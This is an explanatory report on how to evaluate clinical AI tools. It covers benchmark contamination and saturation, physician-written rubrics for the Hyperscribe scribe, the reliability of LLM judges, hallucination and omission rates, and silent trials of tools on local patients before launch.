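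The reasoning column needs some caution because OpenAI models graded both of its benchmarks and two OpenAI models lead it. This may be a coincidence, especially for the diagnostic cases, where the judge mainly compares an answer with a known diagnosis. Grading the same answers with another company's model would be an inexpensive way to find out.

### Contamination, saturation and thin coverage

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test material. The model's score then partly reflects memorization, and if one model was trained on more of the test than another, their ranking can be wrong as well as their scores.

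Models can memorize this kind of material. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models deliberately trained on medical question sets could reproduce 14–21% of answer options that the researchers had removed. The effect on commercial models is harder to determine because their makers don't disclose the training data. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an indirect check in which a model sees only the answer choices for a benchmark question and tries to reconstruct the question. A close reconstruction suggests memorization but doesn't prove it, because a model can sometimes infer the question from the choices.

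Private tests help limit contamination if their source material is private too. The InclusionMed group keeps its diagnostic benchmark private, but it adapted the cases from published reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which models may well have been trained on. Using new material also helps, though *LiveMedBench* (2026) changed "contamination-free" in the title of its first version to "contamination-limited" in the conference version.

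Saturation is easier to spot. The InclusionMed group counted a benchmark as saturated if the three best of its eight trial models all scored at least 85 out of 100, and dropped three tests of medical knowledge for this reason. A saturated test can't rank good models, though it can still identify a very bad one.

A suite can cover less than its size suggests. Fifteen of MedHELM's 22 subcategories rest on a single benchmark, which may not fit the subcategory well. The only benchmark for "scheduling resources and staff" is about eligibility for hospice care, so it would tell a hospital nothing about software for planning nurses' shifts. None of the InclusionMed benchmarks mainly tests help for patients. Of the 338 tasks whose country the group could identify, 318 were set in the United States.

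### How well scores predict clinical performance

The odd match over hospice care is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Even a benchmark with flawless questions lacks construct validity if it is presented as a test of clinical skill but measures recall.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on three levels of Chinese-language material. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.975–0.997 for knowledge of guidelines, 0.292–0.658 on standardized cases and 0.182–0.447 on realistic cases. The guideline scores would have given a clinic little help in choosing a model, because they were so close together and the models ranked differently at each level. In the realistic cases, the models were fairly good at picking out the relevant facts about the patient (0.770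 on average) but poor at matching those facts to evidence (0.165) and at making recommendations (0.160). All of these are test scores and, according to the paper, don't establish clinical effectiveness.

Interaction with users is another source of error. Du and colleagues cite a randomized study by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which models did well on medical cases when tested alone, but members of the public who used them to assess similar cases did no better than those who didn't. The users' interaction with the model was a key barrier. For example, a model's medical knowledge may be of little use if a patient leaves out an important symptom and the model doesn't prompt for it.

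*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that better test design can't fully close this gap. Every benchmark relies on assumptions about its later use, for example that users will ask clear questions, or that a better score on a proxy means better health. A more realistic benchmark can test the first assumption, but only following patients can settle the second.

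### The MedCheck audit

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, examined how common such weaknesses are. They assessed 56 medical benchmarks with MedCheck, their checklist of 46 criteria covering each stage from design through data collection, scoring and validation to maintenance. A language model read each benchmark's paper and documentation and proposed a score of 0, 1 or 2 for every criterion, and three researchers in language processing reviewed and corrected the scores.

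| Weakness | Benchmarks affected (of 56) |
|---|---|
| No test of how well a model expresses uncertainty | 51 |
| No test of whether small changes in the input alter the answer | 50 |
| No handling of contamination | 49 |
| No clear maintenance plan | 45 |
| Insufficiently diverse or representative data | 37 |
| No clear data audit or expert review | 31 |
| No safety or fairness in the design | 25 |

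Only 21 of the 56 used highly realistic clinical scenarios. Chen and colleagues conclude that the field has an "illusion of progress", in which models improve at tasks of little clinical use.

The counts are more convincing than that conclusion. Many of the 56 benchmarks set out to test medical knowledge, so it isn't a serious fault that they don't simulate a clinic. The audit also relied on public documents, so a team that checked for contamination but didn't report it would have scored zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective, and they mention no practising clinicians among the scorers. But these problems can't fully explain the high figures for benchmarks that don't test uncertainty or small input changes. MedHELM shares the gap on uncertainty, since Bedi and colleagues say they did not systematically assess whether models can identify when they may be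 wrong.

### The builders' reply

Bedi and colleagues answer some of this criticism by explaining that they designed the suite to isolate differences between models and identify the best ones available off the shelf, as a basis for later studies with clinicians. The InclusionMed group likewise says that its results can help a team narrow its choice, but that a particular use still needs to be validated where it will take place.

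This is a fair reply to the criticism that a suite doesn't prove clinical benefit. It also justifies tolerating a good deal of inaccuracy, because a test that scores every model 20 points too high can still rank them correctly. But the ranking has to be reliable, and it would be undermined by contamination that favours one model, a judge model that gives higher scores to models from its own family, or a single odd benchmark that represents a whole subcategory. The evidence that rankings change with the task is therefore a more serious problem for these suites than the evidence that scores fall in real use. The best response is to choose a model by its results on the task nearest to the intended use and ignore its overall rank.

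### Shortlisting models

For the clinic with eight clinicians, a reasonable procedure would go like this:

1. Write down the job in one sentence, including who sees the output. Here it might be "warn a family doctor during the visit when a planned treatment is unsafe for this patient".
2. Ask each vendor which model and version the product uses, and with what settings. Newer is not automatically better: GPT-6 Astra did no better on PhysicianBench in November than GPT-5.5 had in May.
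3. Find the closest tasks in two or three suites. MedHELM's benchmarks for planning treatments would be one place to look, and the treatment cases in HealthBench Professional and PhysicianBench another.
4. Drop any test on which all the candidates score near the top, and give more weight to tests that are private or very recent.
5. Compare the actual scores and allow for chance. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the three best models on PhysicianBench are effectively tied.
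6. Read some of the failures. A model that occasionally forgets a follow-up date is a better candidate than one with the same score that misses drug allergies.
7. Remove products that cost too much, respond too slowly or can't meet the clinic's privacy rules.
8. Take the two or three that remain into local testing, and keep a record of the versions and the date of the scores.

The clinic doesn't need to run a suite itself, which would be expensive for a practice of this size. Running MedHELM cost between $805 and $1,850 per model at 2025 prices, excluding staff time. The clinic would do better to focus on the second and sixth steps, which need a few emails and an afternoon of a doctor's time.

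### Signs that a score will not carry over

The most common warning sign is that the benchmark scored a model, but the clinic is buying a product built on it. MedHELM gives every model the same prompt. A vendor adds its own instructions, chooses which parts of the chart the model sees and may switch to a cheaper version, and any of these can improve or worsen the results.

A clinic should also expect a lower score if the test cases were tidy summaries and its own charts are full of abbreviations, copied text and scanned letters. The same applies if its patients speak a different language, or if it works under different guidelines or with a different range of available drugs. A vendor can show how sensitive its product is to phrasing by rewording 20 cases without changing their medical content and counting how many answers change.

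The clinic should also check who or what scored the answers. In *LiveMedBench*, a judge that gave one overall mark had a correlation of only 0.26 with physicians' scores and overrated long answers and dangerous ones. A judge that worked through a rubric reached 0.54. That is much better, but a model could still easily score well on answers that physicians would rate poorly.

Finally, a benchmark score means less if clinicians will use the tool differently from how the benchmark tested the model. Most suites give the model all the facts at once and grade its full answer. In the clinic, a doctor may not enter a kidney result until after the tool should have shown a warning based on it, or may have only 15 seconds to read the warning.

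## Writing and checking physician-authored rubrics

A developer can avoid some of these mismatches by testing its product on visits from the clinics that use it. These visits have no answer key, so clinicians have to write one. Shah and colleagues' paper on case-specific rubrics describes how 20 clinicians did this for Hyperscribe, the agent that turns visit audio into entries in the patient's record.

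### From a visit to a score

Each case is a stretch of a visit, typically about 400 words long, with the patient's history and the note as it stood when that stretch began. Of the 823 cases, 736 came from real visits by 168 patients. The other 87 were synthetic and covered situations rare among the real ones, such as serious mental illness.

Two clinicians worked separately on each case. Each read the material, compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote criteria for a good note, starting from a blank page or a ready-made draft, and weighted each criterion by clinical importance.

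A typical rubric has five criteria, each beginning with "Reward for". Two are compulsory: one about covering the conversation completely and one about not repeating what the chart already says. An LLM judge reads a note and gives each criterion a satisfaction value from 0 to 1. The score is:

S = 100 × (sum of weight × satisfaction) / (sum of weights)

Suppose the woman with three weeks of knee pain mentions that naproxen gave her a stomach ulcer last year. The draft note records the ulcer, leaves out the plan for an X-ray and includes old history copied from her chart.

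| Criterion | Weight | Satisfaction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for recording that naproxen gave her an ulcer | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Reward for covering everything medically relevant in the conversation | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reward for not repeating information already in the chart | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The note earns 6.5 of 10 points, or 65%.

All the weights are positive, so no criterion deducts points. If this note also recorded a steroid injection that the doctor never gave, it would probably still score 65%, because no criterion covers invented treatments. A clinician who anticipated this kind of error could add one, such as "Reward for listing only treatments the doctor gave."

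### The acceptance test

A clinician's criteria may not capture why she preferred one note, or the LLM judge may read them differently from how she meant them. To check for this, the judge scores her best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passes only if the best note's lowest score is above the worst note's highest score. This invented rubric fails:

| Run | Best note | Worst note |
|---|---|---|
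| 1 | 85% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 70% |
| 3 | 80% | 55% |

The best note averages 77% and the worst 62%, but 65% is below 70%. It makes sense to be this strict, because if chance can reverse the order of the best and worst notes, the rubric won't be much use for comparing two software versions that differ by less.

A rubric that passes reproduces its author's ranking of two notes, at least when this judge applies it. The test doesn't check whether the ranking was right. A clinician who likes short notes might rank the note that leaves out the ulcer first. A rubric with most of its weight on brevity would then pass easily and keep giving higher scores to later versions of the tool for leaving things out. The second clinician's rubric gives some protection against this, but the acceptance test doesn't compare the two rubrics.

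The test is also fairly easy in one respect, because the author can see both notes and write criteria around their differences. It would be harder, and more informative, to check whether the rubric ranks new notes as its author would.

### How selection affects the results

The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics. Of these, 3,060 (53%) passed the test, and the study used 1,646, two for each case.

These rubrics were accepted only if they separated the best note from the worst. Shah and colleagues present the median gap of 82.9% between the two notes as strong discrimination, but the acceptance rule guaranteed some gap, so only its size is informative. The rule also weakens their evidence that scoring is stable, which is that repeated scoring of a note usually gave an identical result, because rubrics with erratic scores were more likely to be rejected.

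Selection probably also made the accepted rubrics lean towards plain facts. An LLM judge can easily check whether a note names a drug, but checking whether the plan suits a frail patient who lives alone is much harder, so a rubric that depends on such a judgment is more likely to be rejected.

Cases averaged seven rubrics each, which suggests that clinicians often kept rewriting until one passed. One clinician said that for some cases the work felt like finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring scheme. If two notes were about equally good, a tie would have been the accurate result, but the method doesn't allow ties.

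### Agreement between rubrics

For each version of Hyperscribe, the study produced ten notes per case and ranked them by their scores on each rubric. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Ten notes make 45 pairs. Leaving ties aside, tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by 45. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If two rankings agree on 35 pairs and disagree on 10, tau is 25/45, or 0.56.

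Shah and colleagues also had o3, an OpenAI model, write one rubric for each case. It saw the same transcript and history as the clinicians, and its rubrics did not have to pass the acceptance test. These are the median values of tau:

| Hyperscribe version | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and an LLM's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
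| 5 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other than with the LLM's. From version 5 on, after newer models had made the notes much better, the LLM's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did.

Shah and colleagues give two reasons. The first is "ceiling compression", which means that scores bunch near the maximum. In the last three versions, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. When most notes are about equally good, small differences decide the ranking and agreement falls, even if the clinicians are as consistent as before. The paper sensibly recommends that future studies report the spread of scores alongside any measure of agreement.

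Compression alone should have lowered clinician–LLM agreement too, but that agreement rose slightly. Better LLM rubrics, the second reason given, can't explain the rise, because o3 wrote the rubrics once and the study used the same 823 for every version, so only the notes changed. One possible explanation is that clinicians had written their criteria around flaws in the particular notes they were comparing, and later notes no longer had those flaws. The LLM had worked from the transcript and chart, so its criteria may have stayed more relevant to later notes. Having clinicians write fresh rubrics for the newest notes would test this.

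The convergence is therefore weaker support for LLM-written rubrics than it first appears, since it came mostly from a fall in agreement between clinicians. A tau of 0.45 also means that two rubrics order only about 73% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Two rubrics can rank notes identically while rewarding different things, and Shah and colleagues themselves say the result concerns ranking and doesn't make the two kinds of rubric clinically equivalent.

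### What rubrics cost

The clinicians spent 919 hours on the project, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 each. The LLM's rubrics cost about $14 in total, or $0.02 each.

The $29.50 figure is an average over every accepted rubric, including those the study never used. Dividing the cost of the same hours by the 1,646 rubrics in use gives about $56 each. By either figure, the LLM is more than a thousand times cheaper.

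That ratio overstates the practical difference, because clinicians write a rubric once and the judge can apply it to every later version. Running one version of Hyperscribe through all the cases cost about $3,600 in computing, regardless of who wrote the rubrics. After about 25 versions, the total computing cost would have exceeded the cost of the clinicians' work.

Shah and colleagues recommend using LLM-written rubrics for broad routine testing and clinician-written rubrics as the standard for checking the LLM-written ones. A small clinic may not need LLM-written rubrics. At 18 minutes per rubric, eight clinicians could write two rubrics for each of 40 visits in three hours per person. Forty visits are too few to detect a small improvement, but they would probably be enough to detect a version of the AI system that had become much worse.

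### Rubrics derived from guidelines

Criteria for a good answer can also come from published guidelines. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this method to build a benchmark of 92 questions on lung cancer. Their software starts with a leading American guideline and follows its references back three steps. For each question, an AI agent then searches this material, gives more weight to stronger evidence, and writes criteria that cite their sources.

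Each question has about 12 positive criteria, sorted into what an answer must, should and might usefully contain, and about seven negative criteria for errors of increasing severity. Three LLM judges vote on whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the points available. A single critical error, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, reduces the score to zero. For example, an answer that earns 8 of 10 points and loses 1 for a minor error scores 70%, but it scores zero if it also recommends a dangerous dose.

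This fixes the problem of the invented injection, at least for errors the agent anticipated. LLM judges also seem able to apply negative criteria. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, GPT-5 agreed with physicians more closely on negative criteria (0.920, where 1 is perfect) than on positive ones (0.768).

The judges in GAPS agreed with five senior clinicians on 90% of decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, which here would have been about 57%. These figures measure agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion, but not whether the criteria were the right ones. Guidelines have an advantage over one doctor's preference as a source of criteria, because anyone can look them up and object.

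But guidelines don't contain what a patient told her doctor, so this approach suits decision support better than scribes. It also helps least when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting, which is when doctors most need help. Only seven of the 92 questions concern such situations, such as managing a lung nodule during pregnancy.

### How reliable LLM judges are

Two people who score a note can disagree about which criteria matter or about whether the note meets a given criterion. LLM judges are much better at deciding whether a note meets a criterion than at deciding which criteria matter. Du and colleagues found 95% agreement between their judge and trained annotators on 3,864 rubric items. In the Hyperscribe study, the judge was so consistent that the modest tau values must come almost entirely from differences between the rubrics.

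High agreement can be misleading when most answers pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% agreement but a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only 0.59. Physicians are also an imperfect standard, since *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that they disagreed on 22.5% of the judgments they made about the same answer and criterion. Overall, 77% of judgments were passes, and physicians assigning passes at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%.

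In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of LLM judges on clinical reasoning. They assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They then gave LLM judges the same answers and the published rubrics. The table shows how often two physicians agreed with each other, and how often the best of three leading models agreed with the physicians. Two scores agree if they are within one point on a five-point scale or within 10% on the longer rubrics.

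| Task | Two physicians | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency diagnoses | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The table makes the judges look better than they are because it shows the best judge for each task, chosen after the results were known. On the 19-point rubric, GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 30% of the time and Claude 28%. The three judges scored the same answers at 74%, 59% and 57% on average. If a hospital required a score of 70% on this test, whether a product passed would depend largely on which judge the hospital chose. Comparing products scored by the same judge is much safer than relying on a fixed pass mark.

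Buckley and colleagues found no sign that the three models systematically favoured their own answers. Using a judge from a different model family is still an easy precaution, but it may matter less than checking the judge against physicians on the task at hand.

They also trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. It matched or exceeded agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks, and it is small enough to run inside a hospital, so patient data can stay there. Showing a few scored examples to a model without this training did not reliably help. However, PrecepTron learns the preferences of the physicians who scored its examples, so if they scored leniently, its scores will be lenient too.

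The same study found a weakness in the rubrics themselves. Given only about the first 40 words of a case, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points on all four cases tested with the 19-point rubric. Buckley and colleagues suggest that such rubrics may reward a good early guess. This problem would remain even if a judge applied the rubrics perfectly.

Croxford and colleagues tested judges that scored every summary of a patient's records on the same nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization, instead of on case-specific criteria. On 40 test summaries, the best judge reached an ICC of 0.818 with human evaluators, far above the 0.47 for MedHELM's jury. The ICC is higher partly because Croxford and colleagues compared the median of seven human scores with the median of seven runs of the judge, which removes much of the noise.

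They also had several LLM judges discuss each summary before settling on a score. The best group reached 0.768, a little worse than the single judge, though the difference could be chance. In one example, humans and the single judge both gave a summary 3 out of 5 for organization, but the group quickly agreed on 5. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another study in which juries improved agreement only slightly and even the best judge reproduced human ratings on only some of 11 criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately for every criterion.

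That is good advice, because an average can hide weak agreement on one criterion. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to patients' questions about their eyes, an LLM judge agreed well with a senior ophthalmologist on accuracy (kappa 0.79) but much less on completeness (0.44). Completeness is one of the two required criteria in every Hyperscribe rubric.

Agreement also depends on which model's answers are being scored. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians applied the same rubrics to answers from 11 models. Their agreement was low in about 6% of cases for the three models on which they agreed best, compared with more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Du and colleagues checked their judge on only one model's answers, so their 95% figure may not hold for other models. A clinic that changes the model inside its tool should therefore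 recheck the judge.

### Counting errors sentence by sentence

Reviewers can also check every sentence of a note without a rubric. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to do this while refining the prompts for their own scribe. They ran 18 experiments on the same 25 mock consultations, producing 450 notes, all written by GPT-4. Two doctors checked each note for statements the transcript didn't support (hallucinations) and for relevant parts of the transcript that the note left out (omissions). A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

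| Error | Sentences affected | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omission | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts | 3.45% | 286 |

The 1.47% hallucination rate is per sentence, but Shah and colleagues misquote it as the share of summaries that contained hallucinations. The notes had about 29 sentences each, so if the errors were spread at random, about a third of the notes would contain at least one. The true share was probably lower because some experiments produced far more errors than others, but it would still be many times 1.47%.

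Asgari and colleagues emphasize that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Developers of AI scribes should probably worry about both. A doctor who reviews a draft may find omissions harder to notice, since nothing on the screen looks wrong.

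Checking each sentence can reveal errors that nobody thought to write a criterion for. In one experiment, a system that extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 for an earlier prompt. But checking each sentence requires doctors to read everything again after each change. A team could combine this method with a rubric by having doctors check a small sample of notes from each new version and then turning the errors they find into criteria.

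### What clinicians say rubrics miss

The clinicians who wrote the Hyperscribe rubrics gave the method a median trust rating of 8 out of 10 for evaluating a tool before deployment. Canvas Medical, the developer, paid for their work, which may have raised their ratings, but they were frank about what they had struggled to put into criteria.

Treatment plans came up consistently, including medication changes, follow-up visits and scan orders. One reviewer said the rubrics tended to be generic, which was mostly a problem with plans. A criterion such as "Reward for documenting the follow-up plan" gives credit for "follow up as needed", even if the doctor had asked to see the patient within 48 hours.

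This is a serious gap because a scribe's errors in the plan can do a lot of damage. Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations most often in that part of the note. Shah and colleagues report that when doctors used Hyperscribe with real patients, 42 of their 107 comments concerned failures to produce the right chart entries. They also report that overly thin plans were one of the two main complaints. Rubric authors could spend more of their time on the plan and specify the exact drug, dose and date the note must contain.

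The clinicians also found it hard to write criteria for capturing patients' emotions. A note can correctly record that a man sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends without conveying how frightened he sounded. Another difficulty was writing criteria for keeping the doctor's own anecdotes out of the patient's history. Doctors sometimes mention their own bad backs to put a patient at ease, and the software could record this as the patient's problem.

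Eighteen comments from live use were about notes with too much or too little detail, and the preferred amount varied with the specialty, the type of note and the doctor. A rubric can capture one clinician's preference, but a higher score then means little to a colleague with a different preference. Canvas Medical responded by letting users specify their own style.

Another 22 comments concerned workflow, such as the trouble with paused recordings. Better criteria wouldn't help with these; someone has to watch doctors use the software or ask them about it.

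## Testing a tool on local patients before it affects care

Benchmarks and rubrics mostly measure how a tool handles patients from elsewhere. A hospital that has narrowed its choice to two or three products still has to find out how they perform on its own patients, and it can do most of this testing before a clinician sees any output.

### Why results change between hospitals

A model can lose accuracy in a new hospital because the patients, imaging equipment, measurement practices or clinical habits differ, as *Personalized Medicine in Pediatric Urology* explains. Coding habits matter too. If one clinic enters chronic kidney disease in the problem list and another mentions it only in letters, a tool that reads the problem list would miss most of the second clinic's kidney patients.

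A tool's alerts can be much less useful where prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, is lower, even if the tool works exactly as before. Suppose the kidney-warning software has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of risky orders, and 90% specificity, so it gives no alert at 90% of visits without a risky order. The vendor tested it where 10% of visits involved a risky order. In the example clinic, 2% do, or 200 of 10,000 visits a year.

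| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a risky order | 1,000 | 200 |
| True warnings | 900 | 180 |
| False warnings | 900 | 980 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 50% | 15.5% |

In general, the share of true warnings is:

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The AUC would be the same in both places because it measures how well the scores separate cases from non-cases, regardless of how common cases are. A vendor's high AUC is therefore little help in predicting how many warnings will be false.

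The total number of warnings also matters. Here each of the eight clinicians would see about three a week, which may be tolerable if a false one takes seconds to dismiss.

### The steps before launch

The clinic wrote down the tool's job and who would see its output when it drew up its shortlist. It should now add what that person is expected to do with the output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that an accurate system may still have no usable place in the workflow. The clinic also sets the alert threshold at this stage. A lower threshold catches more risky orders but adds false warnings, so the choice depends on which error does more harm. If the team instead tries ten thresholds on the test data and reports the best result, it will overestimate the tool's performance.

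Next, the clinic runs the tool on past local records. This is quick and exposes problems such as missing data, but it can make the tool look better than it is, because old charts include information added after the visit. For example, a kidney result that arrived on Thursday now appears in the chart for Tuesday's visit.

In a silent trial, the software has only the information available at the time of each prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using this phase to measure missing data, delays, and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't built for. It also recommends checking calibration, meaning whether about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% actually have the event.

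The length of the trial should depend on the number of cases needed. Measuring a sensitivity of around 90% to within 10 percentage points takes about 35 risky orders, which the example clinic would collect in nine weeks. Measuring it to within 5 points takes about 140, or more than eight months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial of a model that predicts length of stay at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The trial lasted six months and covered 1,052 admissions.

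Most of the work is finding the cases the tool missed, because someone has to check the visits that had no warning. The clinic should also decide beforehand what a reviewer should do if a silent warning turns out to be right and the patient is still taking the drug.

The clinic then compares results by patient group. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes such a check at Stanford of a model that identifies hospital patients for advance care planning (discussing the care they would want if they became very ill). Measured against clinicians' judgments of 225 patients, 80% of the model's flags were correct overall, but only 29% for Hispanic or Latino patients whose recorded race was "Other".

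Prevalence explains part of that gap. Clinicians judged 44% of all patients to be suitable, but only 16% of this group. If the model's overall sensitivity (69%) and specificity (87%) held in this group, about 50% of its flags there would be correct. The rest of the gap could reflect a weakness in the model, or it could be chance, because the model flagged only 85 patients in total. The clinic would need more cases to tell which.

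Finally, the clinic decides whether to launch the tool, using criteria it wrote before seeing the results. For the kidney warnings, the criteria might require the tool to flag at least 85% of risky orders, give each clinician no more than four warnings a week, and find the kidney result in 95% of the charts that contain one. Without such criteria, a clinic that has already paid for the licence will be tempted to accept almost any result.

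A silent trial can also improve how a tool is set up. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation of a chest X-ray tool in England's National Health Service, in which the team used the silent results to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents.

### A failure caused by file format

The model for infants' swollen kidneys, whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, shows how a team can find the cause of a failure. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which kidneys will need surgery for a blockage. Its developers had data on 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients, and they set the alert threshold to reach 90% sensitivity because missing a blockage would be especially harmful. The first silent trial, from August to December 2020, covered 523 kidneys, and the model flagged all of them at that threshold.

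The researchers suspected the patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image files, and tested each explanation:

| Change | AUC in the first silent trial |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Give the model age and side | 0.51 |
| Same, with age blanked out | 0.57 |
| Same, with side blanked out | 0.54 |
| Give it age and side, and save the new images as JPEG files | 0.85 |

The original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. *The silent trial* lists all three differences in its summary, but the file format accounts for nearly all the loss.

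The team retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUC was 0.91, sensitivity was 97% and specificity was 54%. Only 75 of the kidneys were blocked, so about one flag in five would have been correct. That rate may be acceptable if flagged patients get closer follow-up, but not if they go straight to surgery.

Sensitivity was at least 95% in every patient group where the team could measure it, but some groups were tiny. The 100% for girls came from six blocked kidneys, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 54%.

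### The fall from 0.95 to 0.70

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), a review of hospital AI, reports what seems to be another large failure. A model for diagnosing COVID-19 had an AUC above 0.95 on open datasets, but this dropped to 0.70 after deployment. The drop does not necessarily mean that the tool worked well until launch.

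The original study gives a different picture. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*, tested the model several times before and after connecting it to the record system of 12 Minnesota hospitals:

| Test | X-rays | Share with COVID-19 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public image collections | Sample | Varied | Over 0.95 |
| Own hospitals, July 2020 | 7,005 | 25.4% | 0.80 |
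| Indiana University | 10,002 | 30% | 0.76 |
| Emory University | 2,002 | 50% | 0.72 |
| Own hospitals, live, first week | 683 | 20.4% | 0.70 |
| Own hospitals, live, weeks 8–19 | 5,335 | 4.8% | 0.70 |

(For Emory, AuntMinnie's *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial* gives 0.66, from the later journal version.)

The 0.95 came from public image collections, not from the hospitals that used the tool, and Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic. In those collections, the COVID-19 images came from different sources than the other images, so a model could score well partly by recognizing an image's source. More than half of the drop had already appeared when the team tested the model on its own patients before launch. Performance stayed about the same after launch, so this isn't an example of drift.

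The remaining fall, from 0.80 to 0.70, probably has something to do with the choice of patients. The July test used all adult X-rays, but the live test left out patients already known to have COVID-19, who may have been easier to recognize. A local test on past records should therefore include only the kind of patient clinicians will use the tool for.

Local data can also help a model succeed. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* describes a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays at a national COVID-19 screening facility. Its developers adjusted it using more than 4,000 images from their own institution, and it reached an AUC of 0.95 on live data. But its task was easier than the Minnesota model's, because it had to match what two senior radiologists could see, while the Minnesota model had to detect an infection that sometimes leaves no visible trace on an X-ray.

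### What to measure for generative tools

No single accuracy figure works for a generative tool, because a generated note can give the right diagnosis, omit the follow-up visit and list an allergy the patient doesn't have. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy for predictive models, but "usefulness of generated text" for generative ones.

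Before launching a tool, a clinic should set separate limits for invented statements, omissions and errors that could change treatment, because usefulness is too vague a criterion. It should also record how many drafts doctors have to correct, and run the same cases several times because the output can vary.

An ambient scribe can go through a silent trial too. With the patient's consent, the software drafts a note that the doctor doesn't see, the doctor writes the usual note, and a colleague checks both against the recording. If 100 drafts contain no major errors, the true rate is probably below 3%, which at 10,000 visits a year could still mean up to 300 notes with major errors.

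Results should also be broken down by task. Conteh and colleagues describe a voice-based system that completed 94% of questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatments, a difference that an average could hide. They also cite a chatbot for care around the time of surgery that scored 4.46 out of 5 for explainability and gave consistent answers (kappa 0.77–0.89) across 240 interactions. A chatbot can explain wrong advice clearly and give it consistently, so neither measure shows whether the advice was right.

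### How many hospitals test locally

The main figures for the United States come from the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these shares of the hospitals that used predictive AI:

| Evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
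| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* gives 44% for bias testing in 2023, which matches the share that tested most or all of their models. Another 29% tested some or a few, so counting any testing would raise the figure to about 73%.

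In 2024, 15% of the hospitals didn't know whether they had evaluated any models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they had evaluated any for bias. Only about 3% said they had evaluated none for accuracy, and about 5% said the same for bias. The person answering is usually the one who knows most about the hospital's technology, so these "don't know" answers are a bad sign.

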